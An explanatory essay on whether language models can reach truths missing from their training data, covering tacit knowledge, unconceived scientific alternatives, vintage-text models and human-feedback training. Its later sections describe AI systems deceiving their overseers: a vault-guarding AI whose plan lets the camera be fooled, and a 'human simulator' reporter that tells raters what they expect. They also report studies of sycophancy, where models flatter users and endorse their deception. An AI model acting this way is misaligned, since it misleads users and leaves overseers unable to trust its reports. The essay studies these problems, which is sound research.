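### Experiences without a name

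People sometimes leave an experience out of writing because they have no words for it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term hermeneutical injustice for cases where people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it and has given their group little say in forming shared concepts.

Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an investigator asked why she had left. She had no name for what had happened and was ashamed to describe it, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. In 1975, she and a group of other women compared their experiences, found that they all had similar stories, and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

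"Personal reasons" was not exactly false, but it left out the most important fact. A model trained only on such forms could not recover that fact, because people also gave personal reasons when they were ill, getting married or moving house. Letters, diaries, novels and transfer requests might contain more. If several women described the same behaviour by their employers and then left their jobs, a model could connect their accounts without having a name for the pattern. This seems easier than inventing a new theory, since the women had already described the events. The model would still have to recognise that acts people dismissed as flirting or bad manners were the same kind of wrong, and that it was connected with work.

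Ramsoomair doubts that models can do this, because such a gap is a lack of shared concepts as well as data. Following Fricker, she adds that these gaps tend to occur where powerful people have no interest in an accurate account or actively oppose one. The surviving records are less reliable as a result, because the powerful often decide what goes into them. But the women in Wood's group had all lived through harassment without seeing how common it was, and they found the pattern by comparing their stories. A model can compare far more stories than any group of people can, but only if someone has written them down, and shame and fear of dismissal probably kept many women from doing so.

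A present-day model has the concept of sexual harassment and can look for it in older documents, but it still has difficulty finding experiences that have no name yet.

### Skills that experts cannot explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A skilled teacher may know how to respond to a child's mistake but be unable to explain how they decide. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. An AI will not learn it from teachers' explanations, but it might learn it from examples of what they do.

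Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using online maths tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. Earlier research had used interviews with four expert tutors to develop a three-step framework for responding to mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. For comparison, they also had it write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

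The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths. Each person read one of the guides, read the experts' framework or got no guidance, and then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. The final analysis included 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted each novice's average score from the average score of an expert who had answered the same child.

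| Guidance the novices read | Remaining gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide from the conversations reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' framework did. Most of this advantage was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Tutors using the guide were supposed to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, whereas the experts' framework listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. The experts may have encouraged children so routinely that they did not think of it as an important decision.

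It is less clear that nobody had put this knowledge into words. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using different kinds of guidance. Replies based on general tutoring tips from two college websites scored at least as well for caring as replies based on the guide from the conversations. But replies based on the guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness, which is better evidence that GPT-4o had learned something specific about teaching maths. Presentation also seems to have mattered, since the version limited to three steps helped novices no more than the experts' framework did.

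The scores are reasonably trustworthy, because eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies and their rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. But the novices only imagined they were tutoring, so the experiment does not show whether children would have learned more from their replies.

The method needs a capable model and enough examples. When GPT-4o saw only one to three conversations, its guides gave unstable results that were no better than the experts' original replies. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, produced guides that did worse than the experts' framework even with the full set of conversations. Someone also had to decide which tutors were experts, and if those tutors had shared a bad habit, the model could have passed it on as good practice.

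Tutoring by text is unusually easy for an AI to learn from because the conversation records everything the tutor and the child said to each other. A baker who judges dough by touch leaves behind only a recipe and a loaf, and even a video of the baker's hands would not show how the dough felt.

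## Ideas that nobody has yet had

Some truths are unknown to everyone because they depend on a theory that nobody has thought of. They differ from a baker's feel for good dough, which the baker has even if nobody has put it into words. Philosophers of science call a theory an unconceived alternative if it fits the available evidence but has not occurred to anyone. No corpus contains such a theory, so a language model could reach it only by coming up with it.

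Charles Darwin overlooked a possible explanation of heredity. In 1868, he proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs, pass to the child and grow into the same parts again. A child's hand would resemble its parent's because gemmules from the parent's hand helped to form it. But the two hands could also be alike because both developed from the same hereditary material, which passes from one generation to the next and is not produced by the hands. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, proposed a theory of this kind in the 1870s, and genetics later confirmed the basic idea. Kyle Stanford, in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), treats the case as a failure of imagination, in which Darwin never thought of this explanation rather than considering and rejecting it.

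### Stanford's argument

In the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford used cases like this one to argue against scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true:

1. Scientists support many of their fundamental theories by ruling out the rivals they can think of.
2. This method is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among those they have considered.
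3. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time about equally well.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at this.
5. So today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived, and we should not assume that these theories are true.

Premise 1 describes a familiar way of reasoning. A doctor thinks of several possible causes of a fever, rules out all but one, and settles on that one. Konstantinou (2022), in notes on the book, traces the worry behind premise 2 to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" In 1850, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. This contradicted Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and seemed to leave only the theory that it is a wave. Quantum physics later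 supplied a third possibility, in which light behaves in some ways like a particle and in others like a wave.

Premise 3 is a claim about history. Votsis stresses in a review of the book that later scientists thought of these alternatives and adopted them, so they are not far-fetched possibilities that a philosopher made up. Physicists in 1900 could reasonably have thought that only Newton's mechanics fitted the evidence, but within 30 years they had relativity and quantum mechanics.

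Some realists reply that Stanford's argument is less original than it looks. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) reports Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford combines two older arguments. The first is that the same evidence can support several theories. For example, Eratosthenes's two shadow records fit both a round Earth and a flat Earth with a nearby Sun. The second is that many successful theories have turned out to be false. If realists can answer both arguments, they may not need a separate answer to Stanford.

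A common answer is to believe only the parts of a theory that explain its success. Newton's equations survive as a good approximation at low speeds, and Darwin's 1868 theory of pangenesis was right that children inherit something material from their parents. This defence works better in hindsight, because nobody in 1868 could have been sure which parts of pangenesis would last.

Other critics attack premise 4. Darwin knew little about cells, so his failure may reflect the science of his day rather than a lasting human weakness. Science also has far more people and better instruments now. Stanford replied that professional training, peer review and competition for grants make today's scientists more cautious about unusual theories than their predecessors.

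Whether a machine could avoid these failures depends on their cause. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes Stanford as holding that the correct account of the most fundamental level of reality is beyond what current scientists can imagine. If that is because of how human minds work, a machine that forms ideas differently might do better, unless it picks up the same habits from human text. If it is because scientists have too little time or too much to lose, a machine that can easily propose thousands of theories has an obvious advantage.

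### The Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to test whether an AI can come up with a new idea. As *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it, researchers would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein completed the theory in 1915.

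Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, suggested a more general version, which they later worked out in detail with two other researchers. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough, such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics, and collects the knowledge that came before it. The testers then give the AI the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts will turn out to matter. The AI can ask for the results of experiments, and the experts supply them if the experiments were possible at the time. The AI passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. An AI that did well could then try to make new breakthroughs from today's knowledge.

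The choice of date can change what such a test measures. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) compares how well theories of gravity fit the rest of physics before and after 1905, when Einstein published special relativity. By the standards of 1900, general relativity would have looked very implausible. But special relativity implies that no influence can travel faster than light, while Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. If the Sun vanished, under Newton's theory the Earth would leave its orbit at once, about eight minutes before anyone there could see that the Sun had gone. After 1905, Newton's theory was the one that conflicted with well-supported principles.

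Another problem with a 1911 cutoff is that Einstein had already published the main physical idea behind general relativity in 1907. According to this idea, the equivalence principle, someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A model trained on all the physics published before 1911 would have this idea in its training data. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein several more years, but it would not have to come up with what many people consider the real breakthrough.

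### Models from the past

Researchers have begun to build the models that such tests need, called vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one with 13 billion weights, the largest they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

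To test how unexpected later events were to talkie, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was according to the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure reflects unfamiliar words as well as unexpected events, so the result is better evidence that the cutoff worked than that talkie can predict anything.

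Talkie's own predictions are not impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it rated a second world war unlikely, though its output included a warning about lingering hatreds in Europe. It also predicted that steamships in 2026 would take ten days between London and New York, although the liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Ten days was a good time for a steamship in the 1850s, so the prediction was probably based on much older writing. A model trained on text up to a certain date does not necessarily reflect the views of the best-informed people of that date.

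Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn something that did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few programs in Python and asked it to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. It succeeded only with one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, and with small changes to the examples. In the best case, they gave it a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests it understood that decoding reverses encoding, but inventing a theory is much harder. Larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones.

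Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a more direct attempt at the Einstein Test. Hla trained a model with about 3.3 billion weights on text from before 1900 and presented it with the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. But *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on text that describes how the experiments turned out. If GPT-1900 produces an idea like Einstein's, nobody can be sure that it worked the idea out for itself.

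Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, every word in the example answers had to come from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from common words such as "the". They then asked several vintage models about historical events and gave them a modern test of school science:

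| Model | Text up to | Earlier events it could describe | Later events it could describe | Harder science questions (guessing: about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the science questions. A model that cannot answer questions for schoolchildren would probably fail to discover relativity, even if language models can in principle make such discoveries. It may have struggled partly because the questions were in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday activities, in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but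 was still well above TypewriterLM's.

Scanned books also make poor training material. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple corrections to the scanned text raised this to 70%.

The other difficulty is that later knowledge leaks into the training data. An earlier version of talkie with seven billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The current version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had picked up the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to library records that dated journal volumes by the year the journal began, which let volumes from decades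 later pass the filter.

More may have leaked than the low figures for later events in the table suggest. TypewriterLM could give the date and correct details for only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, although it had probably read about many more. If it were equally poor at recalling leaked events, its success with about 0.1% of later events would suggest that between 1% and 2% had leaked. A single leaked textbook on relativity could spoil a test of scientific discovery.

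These models may therefore fail only because they are too small, or succeed because the answer leaked into their training data. Larger models would help with the first problem. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. But Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become harder to prevent as the collections grow.

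### Disguised discoveries and invented worlds

A model may also interpret a new phenomenon through ideas from its training data. According to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model trained on classical Chinese explained artificial intelligence with Buddhist ideas about wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin with an ancient dynasty's rules for ritual jade. A scholar of the period, given only the same unfamiliar words, could not have done much better.

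A fairer test would supply the evidence but hide what it was about, which would also let researchers use modern models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a model of 20 billion weights, using cases where someone reinterprets existing findings. For example, Hendrik Lorentz had equations for how time appears to change for a moving object, but believed there was a single true time. Einstein kept the equations and concluded that time itself differs between observers. The model had to pick the reinterpretation from two candidate theories.

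The model was right 87% of the time when it was given the real names. It was right 48% of the time when the researchers replaced the names, and 53% when they also withheld how well each theory fitted the data. Guessing would give 50%. On these examples, the model seemed to be relying on memorized history of science. But the test had only three historical cases and two invented ones, and the model got the case of Lorentz and Einstein right every time, even with the names replaced. Larger models might do better on the others.

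*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly turns well-known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also recommends testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which it can't have learned from a textbook. The paper adds that if an AI succeeds there but produces no comparable theory about the real world, we still won't know whether the AI fell short or physics has no simple theories left that people can test.

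*InquiTree* (2026) found that AI agents did worse on research problems drawn from papers published after their training data ended. Scores on older problems therefore exaggerate how well the agents solve new ones, though this doesn't mean that they can't solve them.

### Is there a leap that language models cannot make?

Some researchers think the problem has a more fundamental cause than model size or data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white, you can deduce that any handful from it will be white. If you don't know their colour but draw several white handfuls, you can infer by induction that the rest are white too. If you know that the bag's beans are white and find white beans on a table next to it, you might guess that they came from the bag. This last kind of inference, from a surprising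 fact to an explanation, is abduction.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. But he argues that they cannot invent an explanation nobody has described.

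Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory of gravity made almost perfect predictions. The only known exception was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had found Neptune by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, so they reasonably blamed Mercury's drift on another undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a machine that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and would have added Vulcan too. Deduction could not have helped either, because it only draws conclusions from assumptions that someone has already made.

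Einstein found the new assumption by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would not feel their own weight. Zahavy believes this depended on bodily experience, which a language model lacks. He proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act, so that they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and observe the result.

The argument about errors is weaker than it looks, because a theory can have a serious problem even when its predictions are accurate. Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, and Zahavy himself says a modern AI could plausibly find this conflict. The AI would then have a reason to look for a new theory.

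*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects several objections to the argument about bodies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, without imagining anyone falling. Quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, so this shows that there is another route, but not that Einstein could have taken it. Farmer suggests that Einstein's insight was to recognise that two familiar quantities were the same, an object's resistance to being pushed and the strength with which gravity pulls it. The two had matched in experiments to about one part in a billion. People had also written a great deal about what falling feels like, so a model could reason about it without having fallen.

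Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck's work in 1900 on the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics gives every vibration of light the same average energy, which depends only on temperature. There is no limit to how fast light can vibrate, so the total energy would be infinite. Planck assumed that a vibration's energy comes in packets of size *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is its frequency and *h* is a constant. When a packet is ten times the classical average, the vibration receives only about 0.05% of that average, because there is rarely enough energy for even one packet. Faster vibrations have larger packets and receive even less, so the total is finite.

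Planck did not get this idea from bodily experience. Balani and Panda think he accepted it because the consequences of the old theory's error had become intolerable. They propose that a system can invent a new basic assumption only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, such as using more energy. A language model uses the same energy whether the word it produces is right or wrong. They also cite tests in which one model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about what to write hardly changed.

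The history doesn't support this account very well. Planck was responding mainly to new measurements at long wavelengths, which did not fit the formula he had been defending. The prediction of infinite energy became a famous problem only some years later. So he had a mismatch between formula and data to work on, which makes his case less like Einstein's and more like the kind of problem Zahavy thinks machines can handle.

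The proposed requirement is also doubtful. Balani and Panda do not show that Planck's brain used more energy because his theory was wrong, and they have not tested whether their requirement would improve an AI's hypotheses. Their result about energy applies to a model producing a single word. But an AI agent that keeps working until its theory passes a test will use more computing power the longer it is wrong, which looks very much like the penalty they have in mind.

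### Does new output only recombine old data?

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue more broadly in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that language models can fill gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them. They place a task past this "novelty horizon" if it requires an output that no mixture of those examples could produce, an understanding of causes that the data do not reveal, or knowledge of events after the training data was collected.

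Researchers asked a model to write programs that would generate measurements from an unusual electrical circuit, then compared the results with real measurements. In one set of invented data, the voltage, current and resistance agreed almost perfectly, with a typical discrepancy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. In the real data, the discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms, because instruments are never exact. Describing the whole experiment to the model did not make its data realistic.

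This is a good reason not to let a language model make up experimental results. It is much weaker evidence about theories, since a physicist who had never seen the circuit might also invent unrealistic measurements, and would normally measure it instead. The definition of the horizon is also too broad. When examples have hundreds of features, almost any new example lies outside every mixture of the old ones. This includes new sentences and photographs that models handle easily.

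*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely when a model can state a truth that its data do not contain. It starts from a method for estimating how much of something remains unseen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 15 belong to species that appear only once on the list, the next bird has about a 15% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data can be used to estimate how many others are missing.

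Kalai and Vempala had earlier used this idea to explain why models make things up. If a model's probabilities match how often new statements should appear, it will sometimes produce statements that were not in its training data. They assumed that all such statements were equally likely to be true. Since far more statements are false than true, almost every new statement would then be false, and a model could hardly ever discover anything.

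Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption, because evidence makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. They call the plausible ones the frontier. For example, a chemist who knows many compounds can guess that one new formula is reasonable and another is absurd. If 20% of the frontier statements that a model produces are true, it makes one discovery for every four falsehoods. They also calculate a limit on discoveries. If 30% of the training examples are facts that appear only once, and no frontier statement has more than a 50% chance of being true, discoveries can make up at most about 15% (0.5 × 0.3) of what the model produces, with some allowance for sampling error and badly matched probabilities.

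They tested this by training two models to suggest materials with particular properties. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the correct answers were materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers varied how many training examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. The more such examples there were, the more new materials the models identified. The same was true when the researchers held the variety of combinations constant, and when the models had to find changes to DNA that would produce a certain effect.

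In a separate test on unseen materials from the 2024 database, false suggestions increased along with discoveries, as the theory predicts. Training repeatedly on the same examples removed the benefit of the one-off facts.

These models produced correct answers that were absent from their training data, so models can do more than repeat what they have read. In one sense they were still recombining, because every new material consisted of known elements. Replacing pangenesis with genetics, or the four humours with bacteria, was a deeper change, because the later theory contains a kind of thing that the earlier one lacks. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test whether a model could come up with such a concept.

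A model can still discover a great deal by recombining what people already know. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. It matched what José Penadés and his colleagues had found but not yet published. Much of the necessary information was already in print, including in their own earlier work, but nobody outside the team had put it together. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics.

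AI also appears to be contributing to new physical theories. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a November paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran sets out a new approach to quantum gravity. Chandrasekaran worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The theory covers gravity in empty space and, according to the paper, gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinite ones. Other physicists had mixed reactions. It is also hard to tell whether the important ideas came from the physicist or the model, since they developed the theory together.

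### Hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to reach

People can also miss an idea because no single person knows all the facts that suggest it. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others linked poor blood flow to Raynaud's syndrome, which makes people's fingers cold and painful. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a later trial found some benefit.

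Jamshid Sourati and James Evans looked for such gaps systematically in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They built a network that connected scientists with the materials and properties they had written about. They then ran many random walks through it, for example from a property to a scientist who had studied it, then to a material in another of that scientist's papers. If the walks often led from a property to a certain material, someone was probably in a good position to connect the two. Including the scientists made predictions of future discoveries up to 400% more accurate than predictions based only on the content of papers.

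They then used the same method in reverse, to look for "alien" hypotheses, combinations that seemed scientifically promising but that few scientists were in a position to think of. They estimated how promising these were using theoretical scores, such as calculations of how well a material would turn heat into electricity.

This gives premise 3 of Stanford's argument a practical use. If scientists overlook ideas in predictable ways, a machine can search where they are least likely to look. But the method can only connect materials and properties that already have names, so it would not have led Darwin to the idea of genes. It also draws on published papers, so its network leaves out any substance nobody has written about.

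## Human approval as the test of a good answer

Even if a model works out a truth that its sources missed or denied, developers still train it on people's judgements of its answers, and those people may reject the true one.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, one repeating the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains and one correcting it, and 80 prefer the myth because they believe it. To predict these choices, the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), which equals 80% when A's score is about 1.39 higher than B's. The reward model therefore learns to score the myth about 1.39 points above the correction, and training then pushes the language model towards repeating the myth.

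The raters would give the same scores if people really did use only a tenth of their brains, so their approval is not evidence for or against that claim.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022 shortly before ChatGPT, was an early product of this kind of training. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, report that OpenAI had 40 English-speaking workers choose the best of several answers, telling them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless ones. The workers often disagreed. Munn and colleagues argue that the workers' choices mixed several ideas of truth. A worker might check one answer against what they knew of the world, and check whether another, about antelopes, was consistent with what they knew about animals in general. The instruction to be helpful added the idea that a good answer is one that people can use. The model received only the resulting preferences, without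 the reasons for them.

Human feedback can correct errors that a model learned from its training text when the raters know the right answer. Munn and colleagues asked several OpenAI models 100 times to complete "Two plus two equals". Some of the larger models without human feedback were wrong up to a quarter of the time, apparently because George Orwell's novel *1984* made "five" a famous answer. Human feedback removed the error from all but one of the models that had it.

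### The diamond and the two reporters

Raters help less when they cannot see what matters. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot understand the AI's more complicated plans. The AI predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan and carries out the plans whose predicted videos people would approve of. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

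To predict that video correctly, the AI must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. The owner could therefore add a component called a reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the reporter to give answers that match what the AI knows.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The **direct translator** finds the answer in the AI's internal model of the vault and translates it into human terms. The **human simulator** predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that conclusion. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

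Suppose developers train the reporter on 1,000 questions, and raters judge 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. A direct translator that knows every answer gets 900 approvals. A perfect human simulator gets 1,000, because it also gives the answers that the raters mistakenly believe. Training therefore rewards the human simulator more because of the 100 questions that the raters misjudge, which are the ones where a direct translator would be most useful.

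This depends on the mistakes having a pattern. If the raters had pressed the wrong button at random 100 times, no reporter could predict when, and both would earn about 900. If the raters made no mistakes, both would earn 1,000, and training would not favor either one. Their answers would differ only later, on questions too hard for the raters.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of these points. It considers models capable enough to earn the highest possible reward even when circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every such model will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of simple programs as working or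 faulty. A model trained on these labels could learn to recognise either faulty programs or programs that the engineer would call faulty. Only a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice would show the difference.

The second result is that a simulator is possible, not that one is likely. It also applies only when training has no other basis for selecting among successful models. Developers might find such a basis by looking inside the model, for example with probes that search for what the truthful reporter would say.

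### Agreeing with the user

The simplest way to simulate a person's judgement is to repeat an opinion they have just expressed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the model could answer many of these questions correctly without the suggestion. They also found that raters in the human preference data used for training were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

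Newer models had the same tendency. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the agreeable answers as better and had more trust in the models that gave them. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

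Approval can also favour answers that are merely persuasive. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. This is worse than no effect, because raters become less able to notice the remaining errors.

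### Do strong models copy weak teachers?

If training always produced a perfect human simulator, a model could never do better than its raters' judgements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

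They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 50% of the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would also score 60%, closing 0% of the gap.

With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks such as judging sentiment or drawing simple inferences. Burns and colleagues then added a reward for being confident, even when the student disagreed with its teacher. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered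 only about 10%. Reward models have to make this same prediction, so this result matters most for human feedback.

The students did copy some mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a perfect student will agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

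That last finding may not carry over to human teachers. Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people say, but it had not taught GPT-4 to predict what a tiny model would say. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may therefore be much easier for future models to imitate.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason to take this warning seriously. They show that, for a simple class of learners, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, a student that can only fit straight lines will copy a teacher's error if it tilts the whole line, but not if it zigzags. A large language model can represent human misconceptions very well, so they are among the errors it is least likely to filter out.

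Li and Cai also show that comparing several teachers does not reveal an error they all share, like the one from the travellers' faulty measuring rods. Finding such an error requires comparing the teachers' answers with some correct ones.

### Where the students' knowledge comes from

A student model can do better than its teacher because it has already learned something the teacher hasn't. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that this effect depends on pretraining, based on tests of hundreds of saved versions of language models. Without pretraining, the student cannot separate the useful part of the teacher's labels from the noise. Weak labels mostly determine which of its existing abilities a strong model uses. They may bring out a truth the raters missed if the model learned it from its corpus or worked it out. They would not help if pretraining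 left the model with the same false belief as its raters.

Success on one set of examples can also be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with eight billion weights on labels from teacher models with one or two billion, then tested the students on preferences from other collections. One student seemed to recover 1,537% of the gap on familiar data, but only because the gap was tiny. On another collection about harmlessness, it did slightly worse than its teacher. Keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had after pretraining usually, but not always, improved results. The students may have learned the habits of one group of raters rather than a more general idea of a good answer.

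Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how two people at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting chat preferences. The best of these methods recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming.

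The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that held the correct answers and returned a score. Nobody could supply that score for the questions that worry the sceptic, which are those that people cannot judge. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew.

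### Better judges

Developers don't need raters where a program or a measurement can check the answer. For other questions, they can look for raters who know more. If experts judged 990 of the 1,000 questions correctly, the direct translator would earn 990 approvals and the human simulator 1,000. The simulator would still earn more approval in training, but the two would disagree on only ten questions. Using experts this way assumes that better-informed people exist and that developers can identify them. That is reasonable for tax law, but it cannot hold for the Earth's shape in Silver's imaginary world.

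Giving raters more information has a similar limit. The owner of the diamond could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a more capable AI might find plans that fool all the cameras at once.

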